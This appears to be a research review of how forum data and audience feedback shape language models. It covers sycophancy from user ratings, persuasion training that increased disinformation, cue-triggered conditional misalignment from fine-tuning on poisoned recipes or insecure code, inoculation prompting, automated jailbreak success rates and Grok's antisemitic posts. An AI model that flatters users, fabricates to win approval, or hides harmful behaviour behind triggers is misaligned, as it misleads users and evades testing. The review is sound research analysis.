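Before treatment, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after each of the treatments. Steering, applied to 30 attention heads (small components of the network), made the largest difference, and ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest, at less than two points.

Strong steering reduced toxicity the most but did the most damage to general ability, especially in the 4chan-trained model. Weak steering offers a better compromise. It lowered that model's toxicity to 16.3, with a loss of 2.65. The model trained without 4chan still scored 19.8 after strong steering, with a loss of 2.88. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic text. There, weak steering of the 4chan-trained model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the other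 model (20.1 and 20.4), with less damage to general ability.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose again with more 4chan text but stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan. With preference tuning, 15% was slightly better than 10% on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues don't offer 10% as a general rule, and the best share may differ for larger models.

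They also tested resistance to attacks that search automatically for wording that makes a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% against the one trained with it. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time against both models.

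The proposed explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model represents many more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of feature i as

entanglement(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When toxicity overlaps heavily with an unrelated feature, steering a model away from toxicity disturbs that feature as well.

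In a toy experiment, researchers trained a tiny network to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others. As they added examples of these features, the overlap fell sharply, towards the average for the other features. Toxicity is similarly rare in a filtered web corpus, so adding 4chan text might give it a more distinct direction.

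To check this in the language models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, and more heads had especially high accuracy. Steering relies on those heads, so a small average gain could still be useful. This supports the explanation, but the researchers measured entanglement itself only in the toy network.

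Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic before correction, as imitation would predict, but it also made the toxicity easier to correct. Imitation therefore seems to explain only part of the data's effect. A developer who tested only the finished assistant might conclude that the posts had made it more polite.

The experiment varied the amount of 4chan text in the training data but didn't test the platform's features separately. The models trained on more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. A control with the same amount of polite forum text would show whether additional conversation helps. Training on hateful text by named writers would show whether anonymity matters. The proposed explanation requires only enough toxic examples, so it predicts that this hateful text would work just as well.

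### Does anonymity teach a model to disagree?

A popular explanation for the supposed difference between 4chan-trained and Reddit-trained models is that they learn to object and to agree, respectively, because those are the behaviors each site rewards. Reddit users write under lasting pseudonyms, and readers vote on their comments, so agreeing with the crowd earns votes and an unpopular opinion may lose them. 4chan users have no names or scores to protect. A reply is the only sign that anyone has read a post, and contradicting someone is an easy way to get one.

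The Reddit half of this idea often appears in complaints about sycophantic assistants. In the blog post *AI Sycophancy Was Distilled From Reddit Millennial Safetyism*, futurecitizen blames chatbots' excessive agreeableness on OpenAI's use of Reddit data. futurecitizen cites OpenAI's partnership with Reddit and statistics about Reddit's users, but neither shows what effect the data had. The post also attributes the problem more to Reddit's culture than to votes.

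No study has isolated the effect of anonymity or votes on a model's readiness to agree. Research on people makes an effect plausible, but lasting pseudonyms improved the quality of people's arguments, which is different from making them agree. The comparisons between assistants and Reddit's verdicts also count against the simplest version of the explanation, because most of the open models' emotional validation appeared only after fine-tuning on example replies.

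Existing 4chan models could provide an inexpensive partial test. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, describes two models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 4chan boards other than the politics board, but gives no test results. Researchers could train the same original model on an equal amount of text from the politics board and compare how often each version contradicts users. Posters on all these boards can be anonymous, so a large difference would point to topic or local culture. A small difference would leave anonymity as a possible cause but wouldn't prove it.

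A proper test would create its own conversations. Researchers could recruit people, assign them at random to four versions of a forum, and give every group the same questions and length limits. One version would have lasting pseudonyms and visible votes, one only the pseudonyms, one only the votes, and one neither. The researchers would then select posts so that the four datasets matched in length and in number of posts per question, and train a separate copy of the same model on each.

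The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers for how often each model contradicts a user.

| | Lasting pseudonyms | No names |
|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | 20% | 22% |
| No votes | 30% | 32% |

Here, removing votes adds 10 points whether or not people have names, while removing names adds only 2. Someone who compared only Reddit with 4chan would find a 12-point difference and could easily attribute all of it to anonymity.

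The experiment would be large but feasible. The Twitter experiment used 1.22 million tokens for each condition. At an average of 60 tokens per post, matching that would take about 20,000 posts for each version of the forum, or 80,000 in total. Two thousand people could produce these by writing 40 posts each. Researchers would also need a copy of the model trained on neutral text, and several training runs per condition to measure chance variation.

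To measure disagreement, researchers should have users state both true and false opinions in ordinary chats, then label whether the model agrees. This distinguishes a model that has become more accurate, and so objects only to false statements, from one that has learned to contradict and objects to true statements too. The test should also include matters of taste, because a model can't settle those by knowing more facts.

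The researchers should analyse the results both with and without matching the posts on tone, because part of anonymity's effect may come from the rudeness it encourages.

Researchers could also train one model on posts that show the writers' names and scores, and another on the same posts with both removed. If the two models behaved the same way, the words alone would account for the effect. If they behaved differently, a developer could change what a model learns from a forum by choosing which labels to keep.

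## Training models to win an audience's approval

An audience can shape a model in two ways. In the first, readers' likes and votes help determine which human posts enter the training data, and the model learns to imitate those posts, as it did with the popular tweets. In the second, the model writes something, an audience scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The second way can produce habits that nobody in the audience has, because training reinforces any output that scores well.

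### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open assistants, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

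For each training item, the model wrote two versions, reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, each with a short biography. For each member, it commented on both versions from that person's point of view and chose the one they would buy, vote for or like.

In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers kept the version that most of the audience chose and discarded the other. They then trained the model to reproduce the winner, using the loss

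L(RFT) = −average of log π(m | a),

where a is the source item, m is the winning version with its reasoning, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model gives it. The second method, text feedback, adds the audience's comments:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ × average of Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂).

Here tᵢ is audience member i's comment on the two versions m₁ and m₂, the sum covers all 20 members, and λ, set to 1, controls the weight given to the comments. The model therefore learns to predict what the audience will think as well as to write like the winner.

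The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.1% to 57.5% of comparisons judged by the simulated audience. GPT-4o also checked all the texts for unwanted content, with these results:

| Content | Model | Untrained (%) | Rejection fine-tuning (%) | Text feedback (%) | Relative change with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +39.6% |
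| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +14.0% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +39.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +188.6% |
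| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −28.9% |

The most striking figure, the 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. On the same task, Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular with the audience.

Both changes depend heavily on the starting figure. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The untrained models had not been trained on feedback from either audience, so their two sets of results should differ only by chance. Untrained Qwen's disinformation rate was 1.66% in one set and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. After text feedback, Qwen's rate was 4.79% with both audiences, while Llama's was 5.53% and 5.66%. Qwen's increase therefore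 seems real, but it could be 189% or 77% depending on the starting figure, and Llama's rate barely fell with the second audience.

Populism and misrepresentation rose on average with the second audience too. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The trade-off was less consistent than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama with text feedback and the second from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches were barely more popular, winning 50.1% of comparisons, yet the number containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15. Fine-tuning a model on its own output may have caused some of these changes, regardless of audience approval. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy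 on versions picked at random.

The checks were also narrower than their names suggest. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked only for numbers that weren't in the source. It would catch a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80 but miss a false accusation without numbers. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back". Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for four of the checks and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Only ten of the 20 examples for each check were harmless, which is too few to measure the rate of false alarms when the content is this rare.

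The simulated audience is another weakness. One model played every member, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When members chose between social media posts, they saw the posts but not the news article, so the writer faced no penalty for inventing a number. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise fabrication.

In a test of one result on people, 38 participants compared pitches by Llama before and after training on text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But GPT-4o flagged only 2.60% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresentation, so people must usually have preferred them for other reasons. The experiment shows that a model can learn to please a real audience by training on a simulated one, but gives little evidence that it has to deceive people to do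 so.

El and Zou call the results emergent misalignment, but they looked for harmful content only in the tasks the models had trained on.

### Hearts from real users

Meta has run a similar experiment on real users, with a better control. Users can put a heart on its assistant's replies, but do so for only about 0.1% of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which scores another model's output, to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. They trained it on a million replies, some with hearts and some without.

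They then trained three versions of a Llama assistant with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
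| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and both versions trained for hearts ended about half as many replies with a question, such as an offer of more help. Reply length barely changed. With the higher weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished.

The cause appears to be the timing of hearts. People often give them at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the assistant learned to produce them, ending conversations early although nobody had asked for that.

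This is unusually direct evidence that audience feedback can change a disposition, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. At the lower weight, the number of closing questions halved, while hearts rose by only about 10 per 100,000 replies. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues note that weighting hearts more heavily leaves less training effort for the other goals, so any additional reward might have lowered the helpfulness score.

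### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

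The update changed several things, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

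Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled them when tests showed that users kept coming back.

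OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent a mistake. But OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published results for a version without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. Meta's experiment included such a control, but Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy.

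### Whether people reward flattery

Recent studies suggest that users don't always prefer more flattery. If they did, training on their ratings would push a model towards it without limit. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants did rate sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. But the study compared only two kinds of reply, so it couldn't show whether approval keeps rising as flattery increases.

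*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared AI replies at five levels of validation, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants found replies warmest at the middle level, where the AI supported the user but still gave a balanced analysis. Quality ratings also fell once replies became sycophantic, though somewhat less in some relationship conflicts.

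Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to be more objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model.

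A developer who followed these ratings would have a reason not to make the model firmer, but no clear reason to make it more flattering. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for chats with "disempowerment potential", meaning chats that could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. These chats received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often with regret. People rate a reply before they know how it will turn out, so their ratings don't reflect any later regret.

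These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The bias also doesn't necessarily carry over to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts and had one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, pick the best. This didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much.

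Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when training does amplify such a bias. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply y to a prompt x according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward(x, y)),

where β is how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the share of endorsements rises to about 40%, and with β = 2 to 65%. If corrections score one point more instead, the share falls to about 8% with β = 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same training method can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

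Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreeing replies above correcting ones. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own, and scored 64 replies of each kind per question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. This may help explain why preference tuning raised emotional validation in one of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested and lowered it in two others.

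### Reddit votes as preference data

Votes on a forum can also become a reward. Stanford's Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 forums. Each pair consists of two direct answers to the same post, with a label for the one that readers preferred. A reward model r learns from the pairs by fitting

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

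An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. (One selection rule in their documentation gives the opposite order, but their introduction and the data fields match the order given here.) Suppose that on the cookery forum Ana answers at nine o'clock and Cleo at eleven. If Cleo ends up with 60 points and Ana with 40, the researchers include the pair and label Cleo's answer as the better one. If the scores are reversed, they leave the pair out, because Ana's lead might come from her extra two hours.

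This rule removes one bias but might introduce another. The author of every winning comment could have read the losing one first, so winners may include many answers that correct or add to an earlier answer. A reward model could learn to favour that style even though a chatbot has no earlier answer to improve on.

The rule also doesn't stop early votes from attracting more votes, the effect Muchnik and colleagues demonstrated. The Stanford team warns that its labels may differ from what readers would choose if they voted without seeing the score.

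Both comments in a pair also need a score of at least 2. The reward model therefore learns which of two accepted answers is more popular, but isn't trained on any answer that the community voted down. The data leaves out replies to other comments too, so a model can't learn from the votes how to continue an exchange.

The choice of forums determines whose preferences the reward model learns. The team selected large forums where readers value helpful answers with some objective basis. A quarter of the pairs come from two forums about cooking and baking, and less than 1% from AskHistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources. Reward models trained on all 18 forums predicted the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model trained on one forum does poorly on an unrelated one, for example when trained on cooking and tested on cars. So part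 of what it learns is the forum's taste or knowledge of its subject, rather than a general idea of a good answer.

The Stanford team measured only how well its reward models predict votes. No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on these votes alone and measured how its dispositions changed. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor, adds votes from Stack Exchange, which would let researchers compare two voting communities.

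A chatbot trained on Reddit votes might not become a flatterer, because most of those votes come from bystanders, while thumbs and hearts come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, partly because that person may share the mistake in it. Bystanders have less reason to protect the asker's feelings, and on r/AmITheAsshole they often give the most votes to a comment that blames the poster. Votes may well reward agreement with the crowd rather than with the asker. Researchers could test this by having askers and bystanders rate the same replies, then training one copy of a model on each set of ratings.

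## Whether a learned habit stays in its original setting

Most people use a model in a chat window, where nobody else posts and nobody votes. A habit the model learned from threads matters to them only if it also appears in chat. Older dialogue models agreed with offensive Reddit comments, but this doesn't show whether such a habit carries over to chat, because researchers tested the models on Reddit threads, the setting they had learned from.

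A model trained on curt posts may learn a general habit of being curt with everyone, or a conditional habit of being curt only when a prompt resembles such a post. Both habits could lower the training loss on those posts equally well, so we can only distinguish them by testing the model in other settings.

### From one subject to another

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* measured how far a trait spreads from one subject to others. The researchers fine-tuned five assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions about one subject, with answers that all showed the same trait. The questions were about medicine or extreme sports when the trait was unsafe advice, and about law or medicine when it was sycophancy. The researchers then counted how often each model showed the trait in the training subject and in others, such as cooking or home repairs.

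They converted each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. After this conversion, the rates lie close to a straight line:

probit(rate in another subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training subject).

α sets the rate of the trait in other subjects when half of the answers in the training subject show it, and β sets how quickly the rate in other subjects rises as the model learns the trait more thoroughly. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the model's first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table uses these two values of β and an invented α of −1.

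| Unsafe answers about medicine | Unsafe answers about home repairs, β = 0.63 | Unsafe answers about home repairs, β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 35% | 26% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

When the researchers trained all the layers, models of different families and sizes fell on roughly the same line for each pair of subjects. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs. In a harder test, they predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other models, which explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope. They limited the spread mainly because the models learned the trait less well.

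In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, a model that had learned to flatter people asking about law flattered people asking about money or sport about as often, whichever layers the researchers trained. This is a reason to expect agreement learned from one forum to spread to other subjects. But the paper used the same format throughout, a question followed by the assistant's answer, so it can't show whether a habit spreads from threads to chats. Researchers could test that by training a model on threads and plotting its rate of sycophancy in threads against its rate in chats.

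They would probably have to measure the line again for each new model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as particular kinds of people, varying one of 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, at a time. They measured how far each attribute shifted a model's choice between two answers, before and after further training. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

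Such patterns clearly helped to predict answers to new questions in two of the seven model pairs. But when Zhou and colleagues borrowed a pattern from another model and adjusted only its overall strength, it did worse in 40 of 42 transfers than multiplying every effect by the same number. Patterns also lost predictive value when the wording of the prompt changed. These personas came from instructions, so the results don't show how far a trained habit spreads, but they give reason not to assume that a relationship found in one model holds in another.

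### Habits that need a cue

A standard test can miss a conditional habit completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20% of the set. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The harmful behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but it still depended on a mention of fish or the sea.

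Another of their experiments used format as the cue, which is closer to conversational structure. The team fine-tuned models on a mix of ordinary helpful chats and the insecure code known to cause emergent misalignment. It then asked them general questions, either plainly or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's plain answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3% of its Python-format answers. With 90% insecure code, the plain rate was still below 0.4% and the Python-format rate was 25.0%.

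A model trained on both forum threads and polite chats might likewise be curt when a prompt contains usernames and indented replies, and courteous otherwise. Someone who tested it only in a chat window would miss the curtness. But most forum habits are much milder than deliberate sabotage, and nobody has shown that mild habits also depend on format.

A learned habit may stay in its original setting even without polite chats in the training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes training three families of models only on harmful examples that carried a cue, and presents this containment as a general property of such training.

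Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the security-course control, in which users had asked for the insecure code as teaching material. When they put general questions into a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A good reason for a reply does change what a model learns from it, but GPT-4.1 had learned to associate some of the bad behaviour with that reason.

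Later training can remove most of a conditional habit. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned an insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful chats, its misalignment rate in Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate on plain questions. Commercial assistants go through far more post-training, which might remove many forum habits but may work best in settings that resemble the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study at Anthropic in which safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

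### Labels that name the source

If models can tie a habit to a cue, developers could provide one deliberately by telling the model where each document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the address of the source website before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out of the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. The loss covered only the document's own tokens:

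L = −Σ log p(xₜ | address, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The model therefore learned to predict the text from the address, but not to predict the address itself. The main benefit was more efficient training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

The team then put different addresses before test questions, which shows whether the model had linked a way of answering to a source.

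| Address before the question | Easier science | Harder science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| A trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The 4chan address lowered all four scores, but each test used at most 1,000 questions, so chance could explain drops of this size. The 7.3-point gap between 4chan and the trivia site on common-sense questions is harder to attribute to chance. Wikipedia's address also made toxic output several times less likely when the model wrote freely, though it reduced an ordinary model's toxicity too, by a smaller amount.

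Labels can tie abilities to a source so strongly that the model does worse when the labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses until the end of training, the model averaged 50.3% on questions without an address, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Ending training with a stretch of unlabelled text prevented this loss. It might also let forum habits spread beyond their label, but the team didn't test that or study what happens after post-training.

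The label doesn't need to mean anything. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average score, so the benefit seems to come from showing which documents belong together. A developer could mark all posts from one forum with an arbitrary code and test whether the model's conversational habits changed when the code was removed.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested such labels on artificial text generated by grammar rules. Models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a longer one. A model that relies on a forum's label might therefore be worse at recognising the forum's style from a single unlabelled line. This could help keep a bad habit in its original setting, but it could also make the model worse at adapting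 to a user.

### Instructions that explain a habit

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted habit, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

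The method also worked when each habit came from different examples. A model trained on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, used Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction only to the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French. By analogy, a developer could attach an explanation only to posts from one forum.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. For example, if a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the loss from the choice of language is about 4.6 (−log 0.01) without the instruction and about 0.05 with it. When the instruction is present, making Spanish more likely everywhere would therefore barely reduce the loss.

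A name can serve as the explanation for a habit. The team taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" kept Spanish from spreading about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping capitals from spreading. If usernames have the same effect, keeping them in forum data could lead a model to attribute rudeness to particular posters instead of learning to be rude in general.

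Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on data from Reddit's Change My View, where people post an opinion and others try to argue them out of it. The team selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic and fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model on 24,000 pairs of posts and replies. In the inoculated versions, the training prompt asked for a mean or harassing reply.

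Four of the five instructions tested reduced harassment in the model's later replies, compared with a model that was trained without such an instruction and asked to behave well only during the test. Irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked less well, so the content of the instruction mattered. The experiment shows that an instruction that explains a forum habit can weaken the habit in its original setting. Because the test prompts came from the same kind of data as the training prompts, it doesn't show that the habit would otherwise have spread to ordinary chats.

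Wichers and colleagues also trained a small model on conversations in which the user proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and was always right. The model learned to agree even with wrong solutions. Telling it during training that the user was correct reduced this tendency for most wordings of the instruction, but the method was fragile. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

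Inoculation can also turn a general habit into a conditional one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and were written in a distinctive format. In tests that kept this format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples reduced this almost to zero in most runs, but including the same instruction in the test raised it to nearly 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters brought the habit back in some runs.

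The result also depends on who wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the training instruction in the test, 21.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Forum posts are always written by someone other than the model being trained, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to their effect.

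*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that researchers can misread inoculation prompting experiments if the test prompts differ from the training prompts. A habit may seem to be gone when only its cue is missing. Testing both with and without the cue would help, but cues are hard to guess. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, similarity in wording to the training prompts only partly predicts which prompts will bring a habit back. Prompts that produce activations similar to those from the training prompts are more likely to do so. An angry user in a private chat might therefore bring out a habit learned from forum quarrels, even though the chat doesn't look like a forum thread.

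### Grok's replies on X

xAI's assistant Grok answers users publicly in threads on X. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,098,394 tweets from 182,707 of these threads, posted between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic.

| Category | Flagged replies |
|---|---|
| Obscene | 150 |
| General toxicity | 117 |
| Insult | 63 |
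| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Severe toxicity, threats or identity attacks | 0 |

The true number is probably higher than the figure Migliarini and colleagues report, which they describe as a conservative lower bound because X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. Their collection covers July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic comments, yet the classifier found no identity attacks. xAI was already removing posts the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), and the researchers collected threads at about half the usual rate that month.

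Three annotators read all the flagged replies and found two common patterns. In one, users asked Grok to adopt a persona. For example, one user asked it to translate a post about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. In the other, Grok mirrored hostile users. After one user swore at it and used a slur, Grok accurately explained why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water, but swore a lot while doing so.

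Grok was rarely toxic without a hostile prompt, so the immediate context explains its toxic replies better than a general habit of rudeness does. But the annotators read only flagged replies, so nobody knows how often Grok stayed polite to hostile users. Training must still have made the mirroring possible. Grok could have learned it from threads where people answer insults with insults, or from post-training that rewards matching a user's style. xAI's instructions to Grok may also have caused it.

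### The posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to code that runs before the language model. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the model.

In a longer statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI says it used ablations and other experiments to identify three instructions as the cause. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect a post's tone and context, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread over its own values, and so reinforce any hate speech in them.

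This explains the timing well, since a change in instructions can alter a model's behaviour within hours, while retraining normally takes longer. But xAI hasn't published the ablations, and it had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers probably all contributed.

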